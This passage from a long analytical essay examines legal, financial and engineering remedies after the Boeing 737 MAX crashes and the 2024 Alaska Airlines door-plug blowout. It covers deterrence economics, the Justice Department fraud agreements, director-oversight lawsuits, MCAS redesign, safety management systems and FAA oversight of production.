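Managers who think a crash is unlikely will also think a penalty that comes only after a crash is unlikely. A manager who put the chance of a MAX crisis at one in 1,000 would still expect Boeing to gain about $221 million from the deception. To remove that expected profit, the government would have to punish the deception whether or not an aircraft crashed. The fine would have to be about $2.2 billion if auditors caught one such deception in ten, or $442 million if they caught half.

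None of this helps if the people involved see no danger and don't think they are breaking a rule, because *p* is then zero for them and a larger fine won't deter them.

### Shareholders pay the fine, but managers make the decision

A fine on Boeing comes out of its shareholders' money, including that of pension funds whose members did not decide how many sensors MCAS should use. The lead plaintiffs in the 2021 Delaware case were New York State's public pension fund, which held about 1.2 million Boeing shares, and a pension fund for firefighters and police officers in Colorado.

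Suppose a manager owns 0.001 percent of Boeing and will receive a $50,000 bonus for delivering an aircraft on time. She thinks on-time delivery carries a 2 percent risk of a crisis costing Boeing $22.5 billion. Boeing's expected loss is $450 million, well above the $243.6 million it would save on training, so even a purely selfish company should refuse the risk. But the manager's share of the crisis would be $225,000, which makes her expected loss $4,500, so on purely financial grounds she should take the bonus. Her share of the 2021 criminal penalty would have been about $2,400.

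This example leaves out that managers can also lose their jobs and reputations. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, left in December 2019, two months after Kevin McAllister lost his job as head of the commercial aircraft division. But McAllister had taken that job in November 2016, eight months after other people approved the stronger MCAS. Losing a job is a poor deterrent if it happens to whoever holds the post when the aircraft crashes.

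### The case for punishing both the company and the employee

Early economic models of corporate crime relied on punishing the employees who commit it, which might be enough if the state could detect every offence at no cost. Arlen and Kornhauser, law professors at New York University, explain why later models also include penalties for the company. Most corporate fraud goes undetected, and a company can investigate its own staff more cheaply than a prosecutor can, but it has little reason to do so if it profits from their crimes. The law should therefore take away the profit and treat the company much better if it reports the crime and cooperates. Prosecutors can then use the company's evidence to convict the individuals.

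Punishing only the company fails because the company can't be relied on to punish the people responsible. Senior managers may be able to protect themselves. Other employees may expect to change jobs before anyone discovers what they did, and the threat of dismissal does not deter someone who expects to lose their job anyway for missing a target.

The more original part of Arlen and Kornhauser's argument is psychological. They argue that people want both to profit and to think of themselves as decent, and that people usually decide quickly and intuitively, then look for reasons to justify the choice. This lets people break a rule for their own benefit without feeling guilty, unless the rule is prominent in their minds at that moment. If this is right, a huge fine that companies rarely pay is a poor deterrent, although standard economic theory recommends it as a way to save on enforcement.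 Arlen and Kornhauser cite a review of research in which the perceived severity of punishment explained almost none of the variation in offending.

Companies have a lot of control over what is prominent to their employees, because they set the deadlines, targets and pay and decide whether to discipline people who break rules. The MAX team's countdown clock kept the schedule in view. Arlen and Kornhauser would hold Boeing liable partly to give it a reason to make the duty to be honest with the FAA as prominent as the schedule.

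Their theory covers only misconduct that employees commit knowingly or intentionally. It could apply to the 2013 agreement not to present MCAS to outsiders as new, but it does not apply to the engineer who told a colleague, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty.

### Does punishment discourage reporting?

One objection to punishment is that it gives people a reason not to report wrongdoing. Suppose a company discovers a fraud by its own staff. If it says nothing, prosecutors have a 10 percent chance of finding out and imposing a $1 billion fine, so silence costs it $100 million on average. It will report the fraud only if the fine after reporting it is below $100 million.

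But if the fraud earned the company $243.6 million, a $100 million fine leaves it with a profit. The reduced fine must be larger than the gain and smaller than the expected cost of silence. This is possible only if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, so leniency for companies that report depends on a credible threat against those that don't. With a full fine of $5 billion, silence would cost $500 million on average, and any reduced fine between $243.6 million and $500 million would work.

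Leniency for the company does not protect an employee who made a mistake. Much of what is known about the MAX comes from candid messages between engineers. Prosecutors built their case against the pilot Mark Forkner partly on his private messages, though a jury acquitted him, and other employees may have concluded that they should write less. Staff at General Motors were reluctant to put safety concerns in writing. If incompetence caused the MAX's faults, such reluctance is a serious problem, because colleagues can't correct an error that nobody admits.

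The best reply is that the law can punish concealment without punishing error. An engineer who finds a fault then has a good reason to disclose it, because only hiding it risks prosecution. This works only if employees trust prosecutors to tell a lie from a mistake, and Forkner's trial showed how hard it can be to tell them apart.

### The fraud charge and the $2.5 billion agreement

On 7 January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. A company is generally liable under US federal law for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. On the same day the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspended the case for three years in return for payments and reforms. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion:

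- $243.6 million was the criminal penalty.
- $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines that had bought the MAX.
- $500 million was for the families of the people killed, or about $1.4 million for each death.

Only the first item, about a tenth of the total, was a fine. Boeing would probably have had to compensate its airline customers anyway.

The families learned of the agreement after it was made. One of their representatives had contacted the department in February 2020 and been told that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication. It had also assumed that the dead were not legally victims of the crime, because the charge was deceiving the FAA. Judge Reed O'Connor, who heard the case in Texas, disagreed in October 2022. He reasoned that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that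 would have prevented the crashes, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, in The Volokh Conspiracy.

O'Connor found that the department had broken the law by not consulting the families, but concluded he had no power to change the agreement. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that the families' challenge was premature.

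### From a guilty plea to no prosecution

The agreement was two days from expiring when a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. In May, the U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve probation under an independent monitor.

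O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024 as contrary to the public interest, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He also objected to a requirement to consider diversity when choosing the monitor.

In May 2025, with a trial approaching, the department agreed not to prosecute. The new agreement was worth about $1.1 billion, made up of the second $243.6 million fine, another $444.5 million for the families, and $455 million that Boeing promised to spend on compliance, safety and quality. Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor.

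The government argued that the deal gave the public immediate benefits and certainty. It said Boeing had made meaningful progress on compliance and would pay the maximum fine, and that a jury might acquit the company, as one had acquitted Forkner. Some families supported the deal. Those who opposed it said that the fine was not the maximum, that Boeing was paying to avoid a conviction, and that nobody independent would check its reforms. They also argued that too much time had passed for prosecutors to revive the charge if Boeing broke this agreement too.

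In November 2025 Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed with much of this but still dismissed the case. He called the risk of an acquittal "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He also found the government's position inconsistent, because it had insisted that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor but now trusted Boeing to do so with a consultant the company chose itself.

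But appeals courts had ruled that a judge may not refuse a dismissal just because he thinks the prosecutor is wrong. He must presume good faith unless there are signs of something like a bribe or a personal grudge against the victim. O'Connor saw no such signs, and the government had consulted the families this time.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended it. They found that a video call in May 2025 had given the families a reasonable chance to discuss the new agreement, and that prosecutors could still revive the charge if Boeing broke that agreement. They also ruled that they had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. Cassell complained in The Volokh Conspiracy that the court had told the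 families first that they were too early, then that they were too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

The strongest argument for the government is that a conviction might not have brought a larger fine, and the families who wanted money received it sooner. But a conviction also condemns a company publicly, and Arlen and Kornhauser think that condemnation itself deters people. They also recommend an outside monitor for a company whose managers have shown little commitment to preventing crime. Boeing seems a good candidate, since it had just broken a three-year agreement. The outcome is a poor deterrent because Boeing broke that first agreement and still avoided both a conviction and a monitor, and no individual has been convicted of the conspiracy that the company admitted.

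### What a fraud charge leaves out

The prosecution was about what two employees told the FAA. To convict Boeing, a jury would have had to find that they deceived the agency on purpose. The jury would not have had to decide why MCAS used one sensor, whether the safety assessment was careless, or how much pressure managers applied to avoid simulator training.

The narrow charge was easier to prove because prosecutors did not need to show that anybody expected a crash. The internal documents don't establish that anybody did.

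Treating the crashes as a fraud case distorts the picture of the accidents. The Fifth Circuit wrote that they "were caused by pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This omits the design fault, though it is a natural summary in a case about hiding information. By contrast, the Delaware judge who heard the shareholders' suit mentioned the single faulty sensor in her opening paragraph. The focus on fraud also narrowed the remedies. The 2021 agreement concentrated on preventing fraud, so an engineer who made an honest mistake in a safety assessment would not have violated it.

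### When are directors responsible?

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, and any money they win goes to the company. Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, allows such claims if directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. William Allen, the judge whose 1996 *Caremark* decision gave these claims their name, called them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

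The Boeing shareholders' lawsuit survived a motion to dismiss in 2021, a stage at which the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to accept their factual allegations. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned safety in connection with the MAX before the grounding. A former director had said that the board had no "tools to oversee" safety. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the claim survived on two grounds: the board had no safety oversight before the Lion Air crash, and it ignored warnings between the crashes. Fortune (2021) reported that Zurn dismissed the claims against individual executives.

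The parties settled before trial in November 2021 for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid, so the directors themselves lost only time and reputation. The reforms were probably more important than the money. Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety, separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

Those reforms helped protect the board when shareholders sued again over the door plug. Zurn (2026) dismissed that suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August. By then the directors were discussing safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the board had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts and poor records, and called nearly all of them red flags.

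Zurn saw "yellow flags" at most. Her reasoning depends on two distinctions:

- **Bad faith and negligence.** Directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough.
- **Legal risk and business risk.** Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but they have wide freedom to decide how much ordinary risk to take. Monthly production targets are a business decision, and the shareholders had not shown that Boeing's targets were illegal.

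She also worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. The reporting objection therefore applies to boardrooms too, because directors have a reason to read fewer warnings if every one they read can be used in court.

The ruling may be weakest on employees who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Management told the board's committees about the problem in 2022 and 2023, and admitted in 2023 that its efforts had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn considered this a risk that managers were working on. A shareholder could reasonably reply that a board exists to deal with problems that persist despite training and action plans.

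Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents it as long-standing law, at a time when other states are trying to attract companies away from Delaware. A headline on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, suggests a bigger shift. The two Boeing rulings are at least consistent with each other. Directors can be sued successfully if they never ask about safety, but they are fairly safe if they ask and then respond badly, so boards have a strong reason to avoid wilful ignorance and almost no reason to become more competent.

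### Shareholders who overpaid and families who sued

Some shareholders sued Boeing over their own losses, alleging that it inflated its share price after the crashes by overstating its commitment to safety, and that they lost money when the door-plug accident revealed the truth. In March 2025 a federal judge in Virginia let people who had owned shares between January 2021 and January 2024 sue as a group. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision on 20 July because the shareholders had not offered a suitable way to calculate damages for the whole group.

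The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Boeing had misled anyone. The decision still reduces the amount Boeing is likely to pay, because many investors lost too little to justify suing separately. Shareholder suits are a clumsy deterrent in any case, because the company's current shareholders compensate people who bought at the wrong time.

The families' own lawsuits are simpler and could cost Boeing much more. In 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, and the families agreed not to seek punitive damages. Most have since settled. A Chicago jury reached the first verdict in November 2025, awarding more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a consultant to the United Nations. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes a third trial, due to start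 in August 2026. At $28 million for each of the 346 deaths, Boeing would pay about $9.7 billion, or 40 times the criminal penalty of 2021. The settlements were confidential and may well have been smaller.

The public learns little from these trials about why the aircraft crashed, because the juries decide only how much Boeing owes. To award punitive damages, a court would have to examine how badly the company behaved. Passengers from the door-plug flight are still seeking such damages in Washington State. According to Law360's *Boeing Can't Avoid Punitives With HQ Move, Passengers Say*, they argue that Illinois law should apply because executives at Boeing's former Chicago headquarters made the decisions that caused the accident.

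In deterrence theory, the main reason to award damages beyond compensation is that some offenders escape liability. If victims win only half the time, doubling the damages makes the offender's expected payment equal to the harm. This argument is stronger for Volkswagen's exhaust fumes, which victims cannot trace to the company, than for an airliner crash, after which the families know whom to sue. Compensation alone may give the aircraft manufacturer enough reason to be careful, provided that its managers consider the possibility of a crash.

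### Changing what managers are paid for

The remaining option is to reduce what executives gain from neglecting safety. Shareholders have tried this in court without success. In 2021 Zurn dismissed a claim over the board's handling of Muilenburg's retirement and pay. In the door-plug case, shareholders alleged that directors and executives had received millions in bonuses tied to unsafe production targets. They conceded that this claim depended on their oversight claim, so Zurn dismissed both.

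In March 2024, after the door-plug accident, Boeing told employees in its commercial aircraft division that safety and quality would determine 60 percent of their annual bonuses, which had previously depended mostly on financial results. This is a large change on paper, but it requires measuring safety, and the easiest measures can mislead. For example, managers told the board in December 2023 that employees had filed fewer reports through Boeing's confidential safety channel than the year before. That could mean that the factories had become safer or that people had become more afraid to speak, and a bonus for reducing the number of reports would reward either change.

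Companies could also hold bonuses back for several years and cancel them if the product turns out to be dangerous. The MAX's chief engineer received his bonus shares almost three years before the first crash. If a company could cancel such an award for ten years, managers would find it harder to collect it and leave before the harm appears. US stock-exchange rules already require companies to reclaim executives' bonuses based on incorrect accounts, but they have no equivalent for unsafe products.

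Delayed pay has the same weakness as a fine, though. If a manager thinks the chance of a crash is one in 1,000, the threat of losing a $200,000 bonus costs her $200 on average, so she will still prefer to meet the deadline.

Paying less for speed avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to imagine a disaster. In the earlier example of the engineer with two kinds of work, halving the higher reward for schedule work would lead her to do safety work again without any threat of punishment. This could help even if the cause was pressure that people didn't notice, which fines do little to address.

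It is hard to persuade a company to reward speed less. Fast deliveries were so profitable for Boeing that doing so may mean giving up a lot of money. A board has little reason to do that voluntarily unless it expects the company to pay heavily for the consequences of haste.

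## Remedies aimed at competence: engineering, safety systems and inspection

A fine cannot deter an engineer who does not know that her design is dangerous. If Boeing's failure came from ignorance, the remedy is to get the missing knowledge to the people who need it, or to build aircraft that stay safe when people make mistakes. Boeing, the FAA and Congress have tried both since 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX, an early sign that the changes were not working well enough.

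### Repairing MCAS and testing the pilots

The most direct remedy was to fix the software. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors and switch off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. With one sensor, MCAS would misfire at the same rate, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure (one in a billion per flight hour). If two sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 squared, or one in 10 billion.

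The two sensors may not fail independently. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both, such as ice or a bad repair procedure, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. The new limits on how often and how far MCAS can push the nose down also matter because they still apply if both sensors are wrong.

Boeing also had to replace its assumptions about pilots with evidence of how they behave. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union put ordinary airline crews in a simulator near London, set off all the warnings that a failed sensor would cause, and observed what they did. The FAA then required simulator training, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid, before pilots could fly the MAX again.

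Tests like these can expose a bad assumption far more easily than they can confirm a good one. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to an MCAS failure. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one crew in 100 would fail, testers would need to see 299 crews in a row handle that single fault correctly in a simulator, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. It is usually safer to design a system that depends less on how pilots respond.

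### Giving engineers an engineer as their boss

In September 2019 Boeing announced that its engineers would report to the company's chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Until then they had reported first to the leaders of the business they worked in. An engineer who wants to delay a project therefore no longer depends for pay and promotion on the manager responsible for meeting its deadline. Boeing also set up a central safety organisation to look into concerns from all its divisions.

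This reform works partly by changing incentives, although it looks purely technical. It probably does less for communication. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, says he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor or that a pilot had reacted slowly to it in a simulator. In a very large company, specialists in one department won't necessarily tell the person responsible for an aircraft what they have found just because they share a boss at the top.

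### How a safety management system is meant to work

A safety management system is supposed to solve that problem by making the search for hazards a routine part of everyone's job. The FAA calls it a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk", a definition quoted in NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report on the January 2024 accident. It has four parts:

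- **Safety policy:** senior managers set safety goals and decide who is responsible for meeting them.
- **Safety risk management:** staff identify hazards, assess how serious they are, and choose ways to control them.
- **Safety assurance:** staff check whether those controls are working.
- **Safety promotion:** managers train employees and encourage them to report problems.

Boeing executives told the NTSB that certain events trigger a risk assessment, including a change to an existing system or evidence that an earlier safeguard isn't working. Making MCAS more powerful in 2016 would have been such a change. Someone would have had to list what could go wrong with the new version, and someone else would have had to check later that the safeguards worked.

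Boeing re-examined the hazard in 2016, but its pilots left the rating unchanged because nobody simulated a failed sensor. A safety management system would have required a review but could not have guaranteed that the reviewers asked the right question. Such systems also rely on employees to report what they know, which they may not do if they expect managers to punish them.

Boeing agreed to adopt a safety management system in its December 2015 settlement with the FAA. The FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary system in December 2020, and Boeing began operating it in June 2021, more than five years after the settlement.

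### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main provisions mix the two kinds of remedy:

| What the Act does | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Makes manufacturers run a safety management system | Adds knowledge |
| Makes manufacturers reassess a system after each significant design change, using realistic reaction times for pilots | Adds knowledge |
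| Makes the FAA check the assumptions about pilots behind a critical design feature before delegating its approval | Adds knowledge |
| Authorises $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists at the FAA | Adds knowledge |
| Makes manufacturers tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, or face penalties | Both |
| Bans a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with its authorized representatives | Changes incentives |
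| Stops the FAA from rewarding its staff for meeting manufacturers' schedules | Changes incentives |
| Protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems | Changes incentives |

Congress clearly had MCAS in mind. Had the Act been in force, Boeing would have had to update its safety assessment when it made MCAS stronger, and give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind the new version. The FAA could not have handed the approval back to Boeing shortly before certification without first examining how pilots would respond to a failure. Deceiving the FAA was already a crime, but the duty to disclose means a company can no longer excuse withholding information on the grounds that the FAA didn't ask for it.

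The Act has been slow to take effect. The FAA did not publish its rule on safety management systems until April 2024, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply. By then more than 11 years will have passed since Boeing first promised to adopt such a system.

Congress also softened one of the Act's toughest requirements. The Act originally barred the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, by then. It argued, with some justification, that pilots who move between versions are safer if the cockpits are alike. Relatives of the crash victims objected that Boeing was being excused from a safety rule because it had missed a deadline. Congress lifted the deadline but required two additions to the MAX: a computed angle-of-attack value to check against the two sensors,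 and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

### Should Boeing's employees do the FAA's work?

The Act kept delegation, although the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the practice created a conflict of interest. The committee had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

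People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey. If only half the representatives had responded, for example, and none of the others felt any pressure, the true share would be about 20 percent. Even that would be worrying, because these people are supposed to act for the regulator. The survey also can't show whether the pressure changed anyone's decision.

The best-known defence of delegation came from a special committee that the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, appointed to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. Lee Moak, a former president of the largest US pilots' union, and Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general, led it. In January 2020 the committee judged the system effective and warned that radical changes could damage the cooperation that had made flying so safe. It also doubted that treating the MAX as a new design would have produced a safer aircraft.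 Its recommendations, which included safety management systems for manufacturers and more attention to pilot behaviour, were mostly remedies for incompetence.

The practical case for delegation is strong. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. If the $1.8 billion is a yearly cost, each employee would cost $180,000 a year, and the $27 million a year that Congress authorised would pay for about 150. Extra staff would also need time to catch up, because the people who know most about a new flight-control system are usually the ones who designed it.

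Delegation makes up for the FAA's lack of knowledge by giving certification work to people whose employer gains from approval. The special committee was more concerned about losing these people's knowledge, and the House committee about their conflict of interest. Hiring more FAA specialists would not fully satisfy the House committee, because it had found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, as in a dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cable was protected from engine debris.

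The Act ordered an independent review of delegation, which gives some evidence of whether Boeing's reforms helped. The panel included Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace lecturer whose sister Graziella died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. The panel's members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews.

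In its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published by the FAA in February 2024, the panel credited Boeing with reorganising the management of its authorized representatives. The panel thought this left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is put on temporary unpaid leave first in a furlough. Some representatives doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them.

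The panel also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and took too little advice from pilots. The finding came almost five years after two crashes that followed from a bad assumption about pilots. FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* mentions reports that Boeing was rebuilding its human-factors team. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

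### How a MAX left the factory without four bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty.

Boeing had delivered the aircraft about three months earlier. The NTSB reconstructed what happened in the factory at Renton:

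1. On 18 September 2023 someone opened the plug so that workers could repair rivets beside it. This meant taking out the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards.
2. Nobody created a removal record, the document that tells workers what to put back and inspectors what to check.
3. The next evening someone closed the plug without the bolts. Only members of the door team were allowed to do this, and none were on duty.
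4. On 20 September an inspector signed off the area after confirming that the paperwork for the rivets was complete. She did not look at the aircraft, and wall panels already covered the plug.

Investigators never established who opened or closed the door plug. Over the next three months, it moved up by fractions of an inch until it came free.

Much of this looks like plain incompetence. One member of the door team had about 25 years' experience and usually handled door plugs, but he was on leave. The four other members investigators interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none had ever opened a plug. Boeing trained door workers on the job, without a list of tasks they had to master or a record of what they had learned. A vice president estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50 percent a decade earlier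 to 25 or 30 percent.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the procedure for removing parts. It named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said the underlying deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

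### Boeing already knew about the procedure

Boeing had known for at least ten years that employees struggled with the removal procedure, which makes it hard to call this ignorance. It revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and sent staff 12 alerts about them between 2020 and 2023. The procedure also came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing itself had reported.

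Boeing's attempts to fix the procedure made it worse. An executive told the NTSB that whenever employees failed to follow the instructions, Boeing tried to clarify them or add information. By the time workers opened the door plug on the Alaska Airlines plane, the document was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. An inexperienced worker could easily conclude that no record was needed.

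Boeing's new safety management system did identify part removals as a problem. In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, the company began a formal risk assessment of removals, which was still unfinished when the plug blew out. Boeing had not planned to extend the system fully to its production lines until 2025, and none of the 15 factory employees and contractors whom investigators asked could explain what a safety management system was. The FAA's expert panel found a similar problem across the company. Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they were so complicated and changed so often that they confused employees.

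The accident is only a partial test of the reforms, because Boeing had aimed its 2019 reorganisation mainly at engineers and the safety management system had barely reached the factory. The fairest criticism is that the reforms were slow. But Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, doubted that Boeing's systems at the time could have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented this removal and put the bolts back.

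### Was the factory under pressure?

Commercial pressure may explain why so many of the workers were new. After the 2019 grounding and the pandemic, Boeing's 737 production fell to fewer than ten aircraft a month. In 2022 Boeing wanted to return to its old rate and quickly hired new workers, many of whom had no manufacturing experience. It did not formally assess the risks of doing so.

According to the NTSB, Boeing's risk assessment before it raised production covered factors that affected its ability to build aircraft, such as the supply of parts and the number of available workers. Boeing did not look in the same way for hazards that could cause an accident. This fits the view that commercial pressure produces incompetence, since managers were better informed about threats to production than to passengers.

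The direct evidence of pressure is weak, though. Several factory employees mentioned it, but most considered it a normal part of meeting deadlines, and none said anyone had pushed them into work they couldn't do. A few were afraid of reprisals. The NTSB planned to survey the workforce in October 2024, but a seven-week strike began shortly before the launch date. The agency eventually cancelled the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It concluded that it could not determine whether there had been harmful pressure on the production line, so its finding about training and guidance doesn't rule out such pressure.

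### Why the FAA's inspectors missed it

The FAA had five inspectors assigned to 737 production when workers opened the door plug. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 possible rule violations. None of the 68 involved the removal procedure, although other FAA records showed years of trouble with it.

More inspectors might have helped, but the FAA also made poor use of what it knew. It normally destroyed enforcement records after five years, so its staff could easily miss a recurring problem. A computer tool rated the risk at each factory to help managers plan audits, but the inspectors whom the NTSB interviewed did not know how it selected areas for them to inspect. Boeing's factories were so big that they would always get the highest risk rating, so the rating was of little use to inspectors. None of these inspectors had yet been trained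 to oversee a safety management system.

The transportation department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in October 2024 after a two-year audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing's production. The audit found that the agency was poor at planning inspections and spotting repeated problems, and recommended regular FAA reviews of Boeing's safety management system. The FAA gave target dates from September 2025 to March 2028 for its main improvements.

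### Limits on production

The FAA acted much faster on production. It grounded 171 MAX 9s the day after the accident, and inspections found the bolts in place on every other aircraft checked. Later that month it stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, which limited the company to 38 aircraft a month. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that a six-week audit then found failures in Boeing's manufacturing controls and in how it handled and stored parts. The agency ordered Boeing to produce a plan to correct them, and senior officials began meeting the company weekly to check its progress.

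Boeing made several changes aimed at competence. New door workers must now practise each task ten times under supervision. Staff must assess the risk before an aircraft with important work unfinished moves to the next position in the factory. Boeing also redesigned the door plug so that its bolts hang visibly from cords when someone removes them, and a device stops workers from fitting the wall panel if the plug is not secure. The redesign is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it works even if the employee is inexperienced or in a hurry.

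Boeing and the FAA chose six measures to track, including how proficient employees are, how many hours they spend correcting mistakes, and how much work is unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. These measures are sensible, but they count only problems that somebody has noticed, so a missing removal record would not have shown up in any of them.

The production limit works differently because it changes what Boeing gains from working faster. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the FAA raised it from 38 to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. By the summer of 2026 it was 47. Moody's estimated before the grounding that Boeing made a profit of $12 million to $15 million per aircraft, which would make the nine extra aircraft worth $108 million to $135 million a month. If Boeing could have built and sold them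 all along, the limit cost it about as much every two months as the 2021 criminal penalty. The true cost was smaller, because the strike and parts shortages would have held production back anyway.

### Boeing gets some of its authority back

In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAXs and 787s. An airworthiness certificate, unlike a type certificate, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had taken over issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and the FAA had issued the certificates in alternating weeks since September 2025 and reached similar findings. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said its inspectors could now concentrate on catching defects earlier in production.

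The comparison is useful but limited, since Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching and had reason to be careful. A better test will be whether airlines find more defects in aircraft that Boeing has cleared than in aircraft that the FAA cleared.

The door-plug accident supports Bedford's argument, though. The FAA was issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate in 2023, so government inspectors had cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft themselves. A final check by an independent official is of little use if the missing bolts are behind a wall panel. Better records and inspections during assembly would have been much more likely to catch the mistake.

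On 3 August 2026 the FAA approved the MAX 7, after what it called almost a decade of review. FAA (2026) describes a much more active regulator than the one that approved MCAS. The agency did or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and assumptions about pilots, and required design changes where it thought them necessary. Boeing had to change the flight-control software and crew alerts.

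Boeing also had to redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The company had earlier asked for a temporary exemption to deliver the MAX 7 before fixing this fault, but it withdrew the request a few weeks after the door plug blew out. The engineers already understood the fault, so the accident seems to have changed what the company could get away with.

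The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026, and Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027. The approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The 2022 compromise in Congress gives airlines three years from the approval to equip MAXs already in service with the computed angle-of-attack value and a way to silence false warnings. Boeing's engineers had pointed out as early as 2014 that crews could not silence a false stall warning.

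## Choosing a remedy when the cause is uncertain

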